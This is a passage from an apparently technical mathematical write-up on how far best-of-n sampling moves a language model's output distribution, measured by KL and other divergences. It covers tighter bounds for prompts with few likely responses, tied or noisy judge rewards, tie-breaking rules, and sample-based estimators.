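| Squared Hellinger distance | (1 − √t)² | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 1.06 | 0.58 |
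| Rényi divergence of order α | none | log[ n^α/(α(n−1)+1) ]/(α−1) | 2.11 (α = 2) | 0.69 (α = 2) |

Each bound is exact in the continuous case, and each can be loose for a model with few likely responses.

Total variation is the easiest to interpret. In the continuous case, best-of-16 moves 78% of the probability, and this is the most it can move for any model and reward. Best-of-16 therefore can't change the frequency of any property, such as the share of polite answers, by more than 78 percentage points. Mroueh later derives a limit on the effect of reward model errors from this bound, and a limit on the gain in reward from the KL bound.

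The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio π^(n)/π_ref under the reference policy. When this variance is high, a few samples dominate an estimate of a best-of-n property made by reweighting samples from the reference policy. The bound on the chi-squared divergence grows roughly as n/2, much faster than the logarithm in the KL bound.

The reverse KL divergence averages over responses from the reference policy instead of those from best-of-n, so it gives far more weight to the responses that selection removes. For the coin, each additional draw halves the probability that best-of-n returns the worse response, while the reference policy still returns it half the time. The reverse divergence therefore keeps growing by about 0.35 nats per draw, even after the divergence in the usual direction has leveled off at 0.693.

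The Rényi divergence also satisfies the data processing inequality, so the same proof applies even though it is not an f-divergence. Its order α determines how much weight the largest ratios get. As α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence, and Mroueh's bound becomes K_n. As α goes to infinity, only the largest ratio counts and the bound becomes log n, which is consistent with best-of-n making any response at most n times likelier. At n = 16, the bound rises from 1.84 nats at order 1 to 2.11 at order 2 and 2.77 as α goes to infinity.

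## Checking a prompt with few likely responses

Calculating the gap exactly for a prompt requires the probability and rank of every response, but bounding it requires much less information, sometimes only one probability. This section assumes that no two responses have the same reward, because ties can make the gap large even when every response is rare.

### An upper bound from the chance of repeats

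Beirami and colleagues prove that for every n

G_n ≤ 2n(n−1)·Σ_y π_ref(y|x)².

The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same response. Its negative logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order 2,

H₂ = −log Σ_y π_ref(y|x)²,

so the bound equals 2n(n−1)·e^(−H₂). For L equally likely responses the sum is 1/L and H₂ is log L. For any other distribution, e^(H₂) acts as an effective number of responses in which the common ones count most. The earlier example with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has a sum of 0.46, or about 2.2 effective responses.

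Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs among them. If best-of-n is very unlikely to draw the same response twice, the formula is nearly exact. A simpler bound, G_n ≤ 2n(n−1)·δ, requires only an upper limit δ on the probability of any single response.

The proof bounds each response's share of the gap by 2n(n−1) times the square of that response's probability. It uses the fact that the divergence remaining inside a response's interval is at most the log ratio at the interval's upper end, where the ratio is largest.

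To guarantee a gap below 0.05 nats at n = 64, the theorem requires

H₂ ≥ log(2·64·63/0.05) ≈ 12.0 nats,

which corresponds to about 161,000 equally likely responses.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) halves this bound. The paper shows that for any policy that reweights responses by an increasing function of the quantile, the gap is at most the function's steepest slope times Σπ_ref². For best-of-n the function is n·u^(n−1), whose steepest slope is n(n−1), so G_n ≤ n(n−1)·Σπ_ref². The requirement at n = 64 falls to 11.3 nats, or about 81,000 equally likely responses.

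### How loose the bound is

A model with L equally likely responses shows how far these guarantees are from the true gap. Each response occupies an interval of length 1/L, and when n is well below L the curve f(v) = n·v^(n−1) is nearly straight across each interval that matters. The height of a straight line with slope f′ has a variance of f′²/(12L²) over such an interval. The function t·log t has a second derivative of 1/t, so Jensen's inequality loses about f′²/(24·f·L²) per unit of length. Adding this up over the whole line gives, for n ≥ 3,

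G_n ≈ (1/(24L²))·∫₀¹ n(n−1)²·v^(n−3) dv = n(n−1)²/(24(n−2)L²).

For all but the smallest n, this is close to (n/L)²/24. The full expression is accurate even when there are few responses. With L = 10 and n = 4, both it and the exact sum over the ten responses give 0.0075 nats.

When n is comparable to L, the curve is no longer straight across an interval, but a different limit works. Let c = n/L and let L be large. Best-of-n then returns the response that is k places below the best with probability e^(−ck) − e^(−c(k+1)), and the gap is

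G_n ≈ log c − log(1 − e^(−c)) + c/(e^c − 1) − 1.

The table applies these results to L = 10,000. For other large L, the gap depends only on n/L.

| n/L | n | Formula K_n (nats) | Gap G_n (nats) | Bound of Beirami et al. (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.62 | 0.000004 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.0004 | 200 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.04 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 9.31 | 0.31 | 180,000 |
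| 10 | 100,000 | 10.51 | 1.30 | 2,000,000 |

At n = 100 the true gap is about 500,000 times smaller than the bound. From n = 142 onwards the bound exceeds K_n, so it adds nothing to the fact that the divergence can't be negative. Yet the formula stays accurate to within 0.04 nats until n reaches 10,000. Beirami and colleagues plot the same comparison for L between 10 and 10,000 and find that the divergence levels off around n = L.

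The bound is so loose because it counts repeats anywhere among the n draws, and a few repeats have little effect. At n = 1,000 the draws contain about 50 identical pairs on average. The formula's accuracy depends on how much the curve changes across a single response's interval. Near the top of the ranking the curve falls by a constant factor over a distance of about 1/n, so the test is whether a response's probability multiplied by n, rather than by n squared, is small.

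A step in the middle of the proof by Gui and colleagues leads to a bound of this kind. At that step, a response's share of the gap is at most its probability times the difference between the curve's height at the upper end of its interval and the average height over the interval. That difference is no more than the curve's rise across the interval. All the rises together add up to n, because the curve climbs from 0 to n, and therefore

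G_n ≤ n·max_y π_ref(y|x).

The gap is below 0.05 nats at n = 64 if no response has a probability above 0.00078. A model with 1,280 equally likely responses meets this condition, while the original theorem requires 161,000. The condition is still stricter than necessary, since about 60 equally likely responses would be enough. The bound with Σπ_ref² is tighter if one response is moderately common and all others are negligible. With one response at probability 0.01 and n = 10, it gives 0.009 nats, while the bound based on the largest probability gives 0.1.

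### Where the common response ranks

None of these upper bounds depends on the reward, although the reward can determine whether the gap is large. Suppose a model answers a prompt with the same stock refusal half the time and otherwise writes long texts that almost never repeat. For n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats.

- If the reward model ranks the refusal above every other response, best-of-16 almost always returns it. The true divergence is about 0.69 nats, so the gap is 1.14.
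- If the reward model ranks the refusal last, best-of-16 returns it only when all 16 draws produce it, about once in 65,536 times. The gap is 0.00003 nats.

The reference policy and its entropy are the same in both cases, so any bound that uses only the reference policy has the same value in both. The theorem of Beirami and colleagues gives 120 nats for either reward, and the bound n·max π_ref gives 8.

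A lower bound on the gap does use the ranking. Let p* be the probability of the best response under the reference policy, and let q = 1 − p*. Theorem 3.6 of Beirami and colleagues states that

G_n ≥ (1 − qⁿ)·[ log( n·p*/(1 − qⁿ) ) − (n−1)/n ] − (n−1)·qⁿ·log q.

The right side is the best response's share of the gap. No response has a negative share, so the whole gap is at least this large. At n = 64, the formula gives 3.17 nats, which is at least 0.88 nats too high if the best response has probability 0.1.

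For small p*, the lower bound depends almost entirely on n·p*, the expected number of times the best response appears among the draws. The bound is 0.03 nats when this number is 1, 0.29 when it is 3, and 1.30 when it is 10. Beyond that, it grows like log(n·p*) − 1. In the uniform example, the best response alone therefore accounts for more than half of the gap at n = L and nearly all of it at n = 10L.

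### The ceiling

The same probability p* limits the divergence directly. The curve n·v^(n−1) is highest over the best response's interval, from 1 − p* to 1, so no other response has a larger ratio of best-of-n probability to reference probability. For the best response this ratio is

(1 − (1 − p*)ⁿ)/p*.

The divergence is the average log ratio, so it can't exceed the largest one:

D_n ≤ log[ (1 − (1 − p*)ⁿ)/p* ] ≤ log(1/p*).

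The second step holds because the numerator is the probability that at least one of the n draws produces the best response, so it is at most 1. As n grows, D_n approaches log(1/p*), the divergence of a policy that always returns the best response. For the coin, this limit is log 2.

K_n grows without limit and passes this ceiling at roughly n = 2.7/p*. With p* = 0.1, the ceiling is 2.30 nats, and the formula exceeds it from n = 27. No selection rule that favours the best response this strongly could produce such a divergence, since even returning that response every time gives a divergence of only 2.30 nats.

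The ceiling also tightens bounds that use the largest ratio instead of the KL divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that selection magnifies a reward model's error in pairwise win rates by at most a factor of n, because this ratio is at most n. If the response that the reward model scores highest has probability 0.2, the same argument gives a factor of at most 5, even at n = 64.

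### Why the divergence can stall and then rise again

A small p* doesn't guarantee a small gap, because best-of-n may keep returning common responses until n is large enough that the best one is likely to be sampled. Beirami and colleagues constructed two distributions to show this.

The first has five possible responses. The best has a probability of 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally, with almost 0.25 each. The second has 200 possible responses, of which the best three have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, in order from the best. The remaining 197 are equally likely. The exact probabilities under best-of-n give these divergences:

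| n | Formula K_n (nats) | D_n, five responses (nats) | D_n, 200 responses (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.41 | 2.43 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.82 | 4.57 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.67 | 7.03 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 9.21 | 9.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 9.21 | 11.51 |

In the five-response model, a few dozen draws almost certainly include the best of the four common responses. Best-of-n then returns that response nearly every time, and the divergence levels off near log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. It changes little until n reaches the thousands, when the draws have a reasonable chance of including the rare best response. At n = 10,000, best-of-n finds the rare response 63% of the time. As n grows further, the divergence rises to its maximum of log 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats.

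The 200-response model has two such stalls before it reaches its ceiling. The first is near log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, where best-of-n mostly returns the response with probability 0.1. The second is near log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. With n on a logarithmic axis, the curve looks like a staircase. Each new step begins when n approaches one over the probability of the next better response, and its height is the logarithm of how many times rarer that response is than the previous one.

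The gap can therefore shrink as n grows. In the five-response model it is 4.09 nats at n = 1,000, 2.54 at 10,000 and 1.30 at 100,000. The lower bound based on p* does not reveal the largest of these gaps, because at n = 1,000 the best response is still so unlikely to appear that it contributes only about 0.00004 nats. Almost all the gap comes from the second-best response, which best-of-1,000 returns 90% of the time.

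A bound that uses the probability of whatever best-of-n returns handles this case better. A response with probability p gains the largest possible factor when its interval lies at the very top of the ranking, so its factor is at most (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p. Averaging the logarithm gives another result of Beirami and colleagues,

D_n ≤ E[ log( (1 − (1 − π_ref(y|x))ⁿ)/π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where the average runs over responses y from best-of-n. For the five-response model at n = 1,000 this gives 1.91 nats, close to the true 1.82, while the ceiling based on p* gives 6.86. When every returned response is rare, however, the bound approaches log n, and K_n is then tighter by nearly 1 nat.

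The staircases also limit what one can learn by looking at samples. Someone who draws 1,000 responses from the five-response model has a 90% chance of seeing only the four common ones, and might then conclude that the ceiling is 1.39 nats. That describes the policy fairly well at moderate n, but at n = 10,000 the divergence is four times as high.

### Which prompts are at risk

The formula is accurate if n times the probability of the responses that best-of-n typically returns is far below 1, and it can be far too high if this product is well above 1. For many prompts, one can judge roughly which case applies without any calculation.

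Short factual questions are the clearest case where the formula may be loose. A model asked for the capital of France gives one or two phrasings nearly every time, and Beirami and colleagues find the formula loose on this prompt, among others, in tests on a real model. Multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer are similar. If the model chooses the highest-scoring letter with probability 0.7, the divergence cannot exceed 0.36 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16. Yes-or-no questions, classification labels and translations of very short sentences also leave few plausible responses.

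A low sampling temperature adds to the risk. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. If the reward model scores the most common answer highest, the ceiling falls from 0.36 to 0.10 nats. If it scores the rarest highest, the ceiling rises from 2.30 to 3.99 nats, but best-of-16 returns that answer only 26% of the time instead of 81%, so the divergence stalls for longer. At a temperature of zero, only one response remains, so the divergence is zero for every n.

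Fine-tuning has a similar effect. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure it with the branching factor, the exponential of a model's average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They find that alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, typically divides this number by 2 to 5. In one series of models writing stories, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and to 2.17 after further training on preferences. This matters for best-of-n because the reference policy has usually already had some of this training.

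Length has a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. A branching factor of B over m tokens gives about B^m plausible responses. On science and mathematics questions, Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at a temperature of 0.6. At that rate, there are about 12 plausible responses of 10 tokens, about 230,000 of 50 tokens, and about 50 billion of 100 tokens. A response would need about 49 tokens, or two or three sentences, to reach the 12 nats that the theorem requires at n = 64.

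This is only a rough guide, because the branching factor comes from the Shannon entropy, which is never lower than the Rényi entropy of order 2 (H₂) and can be far higher. In the example with the stock refusal, the long texts could make the Shannon entropy arbitrarily high, but H₂ cannot exceed log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats because two draws match at least a quarter of the time. The log n formula can therefore be wrong even when the average response is long, if the model also has a stock answer that the reward model scores highly.

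When there is no such answer, the formula is safe to use for long free text scored by a continuous reward. A typical 100-token response at a branching factor of 1.28 has a probability of about 2 in 100 billion, so even at n = 1,000 the chance of a repeat is negligible and the gap between the formula and the true divergence is too small to matter. Gui and colleagues use the formula as an equality for this reason. They acknowledge that the true divergence is smaller, but argue that it is "almost" equal to the bound because each response has a low probability. The argument is sound for the dialogue and summarization tasks they study, but not for short answers. It also requires the reward to give different long texts different scores. If a grader scores only the final answer after a page of reasoning, many texts tie, and their combined probability can be large.

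Datasets often mix prompts that have few likely responses with prompts that have many, and the formula then overstates the average divergence. If a model gives the same answer every time to a tenth of the prompts and writes long free text for the rest, the average divergence at n = 1,000 is 5.32 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. Reporting the two groups separately would show that the whole discrepancy comes from the prompts that always get the same answer, because selection changes nothing there.

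## Checking rewards that tie or are noisy

Even if every response is rare, the log n formula can greatly overestimate the KL divergence when many responses tie. If a checker grades only the final answer of a page of mathematical reasoning, best-of-n can separate the correct pages from the incorrect ones but can't rank the pages within either group.

### From responses to reward levels

A reward level is the set of all responses to a prompt that receive the same reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) both assume that best-of-n breaks ties at random. Under this assumption, if m of the n draws tie for the highest reward, those m draws are independent samples from the reference policy restricted to that reward level, and one chosen at random is also a sample from that distribution. Best-of-n therefore changes the probability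 of each reward level but not the relative probabilities of responses within a level.

The chain rule turns this into a statement about the divergence. D_n equals the divergence between the two distributions of levels, plus the average divergence that remains between the responses once one knows the level. The remaining divergence is zero because the mix within each level is the same under both policies. This leaves

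D_n = Σ_ℓ π^(n)(ℓ)·log[ π^(n)(ℓ)/π_ref(ℓ) ], where π^(n)(ℓ) = F(ℓ)ⁿ − F⁻(ℓ)ⁿ.

The sum runs over reward levels ℓ, and F and F⁻ have the same meaning for levels as for responses.

Different levels have different rewards by definition, so the results for distinct rewards, including the upper bound K_n, apply with levels in place of responses. The ceiling log(1/p*) also applies, where p* is now the top mass, meaning the total probability of the highest level.

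The tests for a small gap are much harder to pass when rewards tie. The guarantee that the gap is at most n times the largest probability is useful when no response has a probability above one in a million. With only two reward levels, one of them has a probability of at least one half, so the bound is at least n/2 nats, which is always more than K_n.

### Pass or fail

Unit tests for code and answer checkers for mathematics usually give one of two rewards. Let p be the success rate, the probability that a single response passes. Best-of-n returns a failing response only if all n draws fail, so it passes with probability

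q = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

Averaged over prompts, q is the familiar evaluation metric pass@k, as defined for example in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), with k in place of n. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of every passing response by q/p and that of every failing response by (1−q)/(1−p) = (1−p)^(n−1). The average log ratio is therefore

D_n = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·(n−1)·log(1−p).

With p = 0.3 and n = 16, q is 0.997 and D_n is 1.18 nats, while the log n formula gives 1.84. At n = 64, D_n is still only 1.20 nats, while the formula gives 3.17.

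| Success rate p | D_4 (nats) | D_16 (nats) | D_64 (nats) | Limit log(1/p) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.42 | 2.29 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Formula K_n | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | none |

The formula overestimates the divergence for both easy and hard prompts. On an easy prompt, most responses already pass, so selection changes little. On a hard prompt with success rate p = 0.01, all 16 draws fail 85% of the time, and choosing at random among failing responses doesn't change the policy. At n = 16, the divergence peaks at about 1.50 nats, when p ≈ 0.15. If a prompt's success rate is exactly 0 or 1, the divergence is zero for every n.

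An average success rate over a dataset isn't enough to calculate the average divergence. Suppose a model never solves one problem and solves another 60% of the time. At n = 16 the two divergences are 0 and 0.51 nats, which average 0.26. Putting the average success rate of 0.3 into the formula for D_n gives 1.18.

### The smallest divergence for a given pass rate

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same expression for D_n as the divergence that the optimal policy needs to pass with probability q. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the matching lower bound, which follows from data processing. Reducing each response to pass or fail cannot increase the divergence, so any policy with pass rate q has at least the divergence between its pass/fail distribution and the base model's. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking has exactly this divergence because it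 changes only the pass rate, not the distribution among passing responses or among failing ones.

For a pass/fail reward, best-of-n is therefore optimal at every n, meaning that no other policy reaches the same pass rate with a smaller divergence. This always holds with two reward levels, although for continuous rewards it held only for one special family of reward distributions. The reason is that a policy that multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(β·r) has only two factors when there are two reward levels, and some β gives them the same ratio as in best-of-n. For p = 0.3 and n = 16, that β is about 6.55.

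As n grows, best-of-n approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy conditioned on passing. Its divergence from the reference policy is log(1/p), which Dymetman shows is the lowest possible for a policy that always passes. A policy that always returned the same correct page would also always pass, but its divergence would be minus the logarithm of that page's probability under the reference policy, which could be hundreds of nats. Drawing responses until one passes samples from the filtered model directly. Beirami and colleagues note that this takes 1/p draws on average, or about 3.3 for p = 0.3. For the same p, best-of-16 always uses 16 draws and still fails about once in 300 attempts.

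*Mining or Synthesis?* uses the lower bound to argue that a large n pushes training too far from the current policy. For any one prompt, though, the divergence can't exceed log(1/p). The argument depends on which prompts enter the training data. Sampling more responses per prompt finds passing ones for harder prompts, which have lower success rates and therefore higher limits. This concern is reasonable, but it is about the choice of prompts, and K_n doesn't measure it.

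In all these formulas, the success rate p is the fraction of responses the checker accepts, whether or not they are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* models a checker that accepts some wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the checker accepts all of the correct responses and 5% of the wrong ones, then p is 0.145 and 31% of the passing responses are wrong. This share is the same for best-of-1,000 as for a single passing response, because selection can't change the mix of correct and wrong responses that have the same reward.

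### A rubric from 1 to 10

How much a finer scale helps depends on how often the scorer gives the highest score. For one prompt, the table compares three made-up score distributions with a pass/fail reward. The tie probability is the chance that two independent responses get the same score.

| Distribution of scores | Tie probability | D_4 (nats) | D_16 (nats) | D_64 (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
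| Each score from 1 to 10 equally likely | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.73 | 2.29 |
| 10% tens, 30% nines, 30% eights, 20% sevens, 10% sixes | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.62 | 2.29 |
| 30% tens, 30% nines, 20% eights, 10% sevens, 10% sixes | 0.24 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Pass/fail with p = 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Formula K_n | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 |

At n = 4, all three rubrics are close to the formula. By n = 16, the rubric that gives 30% tens has the same divergence as the pass/fail reward to two decimal places, because best-of-16 almost always returns a ten and the distinctions among lower scores no longer matter. The two rubrics with a tie probability of 0.24 differ by more than a nat at n = 64, so the tie probability can indicate a problem but can't replace the top mass.

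Language models that act as judges use fewer levels than their scales allow. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 responses in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 different values and mostly gave multiples of five. This was equivalent to using 7 to 12 levels equally often, compared with 3 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each prompt had about four candidate responses, written by different models. Two or more responses tied for the highest score in 77–78% of prompts with pass/fail verdicts and in 40–47% with the 0–100 scale.

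Those effective numbers come from scores pooled over all prompts. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other more than responses to different prompts do, so the number of levels that matters for best-of-n can be lower. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge on a 0–100 scale and found about 20 different scores over 5,000 prompts. But within a prompt, 67% of the comparisons between similar candidates were ties. A prompt with that tie probability has about 1.5 effective levels, fewer than a checker that passes half of all responses.

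Judges also tend to give high scores, which raises the top mass. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 judge models on pairs of responses where GPT-4 had preferred one. On a scale from 1 to 10, two of the stronger judges gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8. Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 61% of pairs and at least as high in 88%, so it tied 27%. On a scale from 1 to 5, it tied about 43%.

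### How best-of-n breaks ties

With ties, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ gives the probability of y's whole level, not of y alone. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, write the probability in a form that handles both cases:

π^(n)(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · F(y)^(n−1) · Σ_{i=1}^{n} [F⁻(y)/F(y)]^(i−1).

They derive it under the assumption that no rewards tie, by asking which draw produces y first. If it is draw i, the i−1 earlier draws must score strictly lower and the n−i later ones no higher. The same count is correct for tied rewards if best-of-n returns whichever of the tied responses it drew first. (One line of their proof has the exponent N−i−1 for the later draws, but this is a misprint. The next line has N−i, and the theorem is right.) Summing the geometric series gives

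π^(n)(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · [F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ]/[F(y) − F⁻(y)],

so each response gets a share of its level's probability in proportion to its own, as the reduction to levels requires.

Sessa and colleagues call the sum a correction factor for collisions among the draws. It lies between 1 and n, and equals n in the continuous case because no draws tie. Dividing it by n gives the chance that a particular draw of y is selected, given that no other draw beats it. For a passing response with p = 0.3 and n = 16, the factor is 3.3 and the chance is 21%, because the other 15 draws contain 4.5 passing responses on average. For a failing response, the factor is 1 and the chance is 1/16, because no other draw beats it only if all 16 fail, and they then all tie.

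Sessa and colleagues found that the factor made little difference in their training, and they left it out. Omitting it is safer with finely graded rewards than with a pass/fail checker. In the pass/fail example, dropping it and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 would raise the failure rate from 0.33% to 1.1%.

A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, has a different effect because it acts as a finer reward that splits each reward level into single responses. Sessa and colleagues allow any strict ordering of the tied responses, and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) similarly assumes a unique maximum or a well-defined tie-breaking rule.

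The tie-breaking rule can change the divergence a great deal without changing the pass rate. Suppose the checker again has p = 0.3 and every page of reasoning has negligible probability. Best-of-16 passes 99.7% of the time under either rule, but the divergence is 1.18 nats with random tie-breaking and 1.84 nats with alphabetical tie-breaking, which is the value the log n formula gives. The extra 0.66 nats come entirely from favoring pages that start with letters early in the alphabet.

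A toy model from Dymetman shows the same effect with only five responses. Three passing responses have probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two failing ones have 0.25 each. Random tie-breaking gives a divergence of 0.69 nats at n = 16, close to its limit of log 2. A rule that prefers the passing responses in the order listed gives 1.67 nats at the same n, and the divergence approaches log 10 ≈ 2.30 as n grows.

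Software can apply a fixed tie-breaking rule unintentionally. Most functions that find a maximum return the first one in the list, which is harmless if the responses are in the order they were drawn. If a program sorts them by length first, it returns the shortest or longest of the tied responses. Removing duplicates and choosing at random among the distinct tied responses also changes the mix within a reward level, since it favours rare responses over common ones. K_n is still an upper bound on the divergence, because choosing this way is equivalent to applying a randomly chosen fixed order, and mixing policies can't raise the divergence above the average of their separate divergences.

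### When the same response gets different scores

Judges that sample their verdicts violate the assumption of a deterministic reward. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also finds that judges are inconsistent across repeated runs.

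K_n is still an upper bound if each draw gets its own independent score. Treat a response and its score as a pair. Best-of-n draws n independent pairs and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is a deterministic function of the pair, so the divergence between the selected pair and a single pair is at most K_n. By the data processing inequality, discarding the score cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the responses alone is also at most K_n. The argument fails if the judge scores all n responses together, relative to each other, because the scores are then not independent.

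The reduction can be large. Suppose 30% of responses are correct, and a judge passes correct responses with probability 0.8 and incorrect ones with probability 0.2, independently each time. The overall pass rate is 0.38, so for n = 16 the divergence between the score distributions is 0.96 nats. But a passing score is only weak evidence of correctness, so best-of-16 returns a correct response only 63% of the time. The divergence between the response distributions is therefore 0.23 nats, compared with 1.18 for a perfect checker and 1.84 from the formula. Drawing more responses barely helps, because best-of-16 already returns a passing response nearly every time.

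If the score is pure noise, unrelated to the response, D_n is zero for every n, because the selected response has the same distribution as a single sample. This is true even if the scores never tie and the distribution of the highest of n scores diverges from that of a single score by the full K_n nats. Random tie-breaking is a milder case. Adding a tiny random number to each pass/fail score removes all the ties but leaves the divergence at 1.18 nats. A lack of ties in a log file is therefore evidence that the formula is accurate only if the scorer would give the same response the same score again. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* points out that soft best-of-n adds noise to the rewards on purpose.

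Noise can also raise the divergence compared with using each response's average score. Suppose half of a model's responses always score 7, and the other half score 5 or 9 with equal probability. Every response averages 7, so selecting by average score would leave the policy unchanged. Selecting by a single sampled score at n = 16 returns one of the variable responses 99% of the time, for a divergence of 0.64 nats. Best-of-n favours responses that the judge scores inconsistently, because it selects on occasional high scores and ignores the low ones.

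A fixed but arbitrary score affects the divergence differently from noise. If a program scores each text with a hash, which looks random but is always the same for the same text, D_n is close to K_n for long responses, even though the selected responses would look like ordinary samples to a reader. A judge run without sampling also repeats its mistakes, and these count fully towards the divergence. *Rating Roulette* reports that switching off sampling made judges agree less with people, so switching it off can increase the divergence while making the selection worse.

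Using the judge's probabilities for all possible scores, instead of a single verdict, can avoid both ties and noise. Girrbach and colleagues average the scores, weighted by these probabilities, which gives a deterministic number with many possible values. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also recommends such averages, and finds that they often identify the better response where discrete scores tie. For long responses, this brings the true divergence back close to K_n. Two experiments with the same judge, prompts and n can therefore have very different divergences if one uses whole-number verdicts and the other weighted averages, although the log n formula gives both the same value.

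## Estimating the divergence from samples

Someone who runs best-of-n on real text sees only the rewards of the n candidates and, if the software reports them, the candidates' probabilities under the reference policy. Either the rewards or the probabilities are enough to estimate the divergence for the given model, prompt and reward, instead of relying on the log n formula.

### Using the probability of the returned response

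Let ε be the probability of the returned response under the reference policy. A language model computes this probability as it generates the response, so finding ε requires no extra sampling. The token probabilities must come from the same distribution as the candidates. If the model generated the candidates at a temperature of 0.7, for example, token probabilities at a temperature of 1 would give the wrong ε.

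The simplest estimate is the earlier bound from Beirami and colleagues that treats every returned response as if it ranked first:

log[ (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε ].

Its average is never below D_n, but for long free text it is (n−1)/n nats above K_n. It falls below K_n only when nε is above about 2.5.

Beirami and colleagues therefore propose a second estimator:

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ·[ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)·log[ (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε ].

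It uses the same information and costs nothing more. For n = 16, where K_n is 1.835 nats, the two compare as follows:

| Probability ε of the returned response | Simple bound (nats) | d_16(ε) (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 1.201 | 1.185 |
| 0.1 | 2.098 | 1.756 |
| 0.01 | 2.698 | 1.835 |
| 0.0001 | 2.772 | 1.835 |

If the returned response is common, d_n is close to log(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always returns it. If the response is rare, d_n is close to K_n. Beirami and colleagues prove that d_n lies between 0 and K_n, so it is never a worse upper estimate than the formula.

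The expression comes from the interval proof of the upper bound. That proof replaces each response's contribution to D_n with the integral of n·v^(n−1)·log(n·v^(n−1)) over the response's interval, which is at least as large. To get d_n, one does this for every response except the best. The best response has probability p*, so the others together occupy the line from 0 to 1 − p*, and the integral over that stretch is the first term of d_n(p*). The second term is the best response's own contribution, calculated exactly. It follows that

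D_n ≤ d_n(p*).

Put differently, d_n(p*) is K_n minus the best response's share of the gap.

This inequality is a theorem, but it requires p*, and someone who has drawn n responses doesn't know whether the best of them is the best possible. The estimator instead uses the probability of the response that best-of-n returned, then averages d_n over repeated runs.

The earlier model with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best, shows the effect for n = 4. Here d_4 is 0.60 for the worst response, 0.42 for the middle one and 0.63 for the best. Weighted by how often best-of-4 returns each response, the average is 0.49 nats. The true divergence is 0.45, the formula gives 0.64, and the simple bound averages 0.75. In this case the estimator is also much closer to the true divergence than the theorem's own bound, d_4(p*) = 0.63, because it includes the common middle response.

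Long responses need some care with rounding. Double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − ε to 1 when ε is below about 10⁻¹⁶, so a direct calculation takes the logarithm of zero. Functions such as log1p and expm1, which most numerical libraries provide, avoid the problem. One can also return K_n whenever nε is tiny.

### Proving that d_n is an upper bound on average

Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average of d_n(ε) over best-of-n responses is never below D_n. They offer no proof, but report that tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical experiments were consistent with it. The theorem for p* doesn't prove the conjecture, because a returned response is often more common than the best one, and d_n is smaller for more common responses.

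The conjecture is true, and it follows from the exact expression for the gap. There the gap was the average, over returned responses, of the divergence that remains in the winning quantile once one knows the response. Suppose the response occupies the interval from a to b. Under best-of-n, the winning quantile has a density proportional to v^(n−1) on this interval, and under the reference policy it is uniform. Rescaling the interval changes neither shape, so the remaining divergence depends only on the ratio s = a/b:

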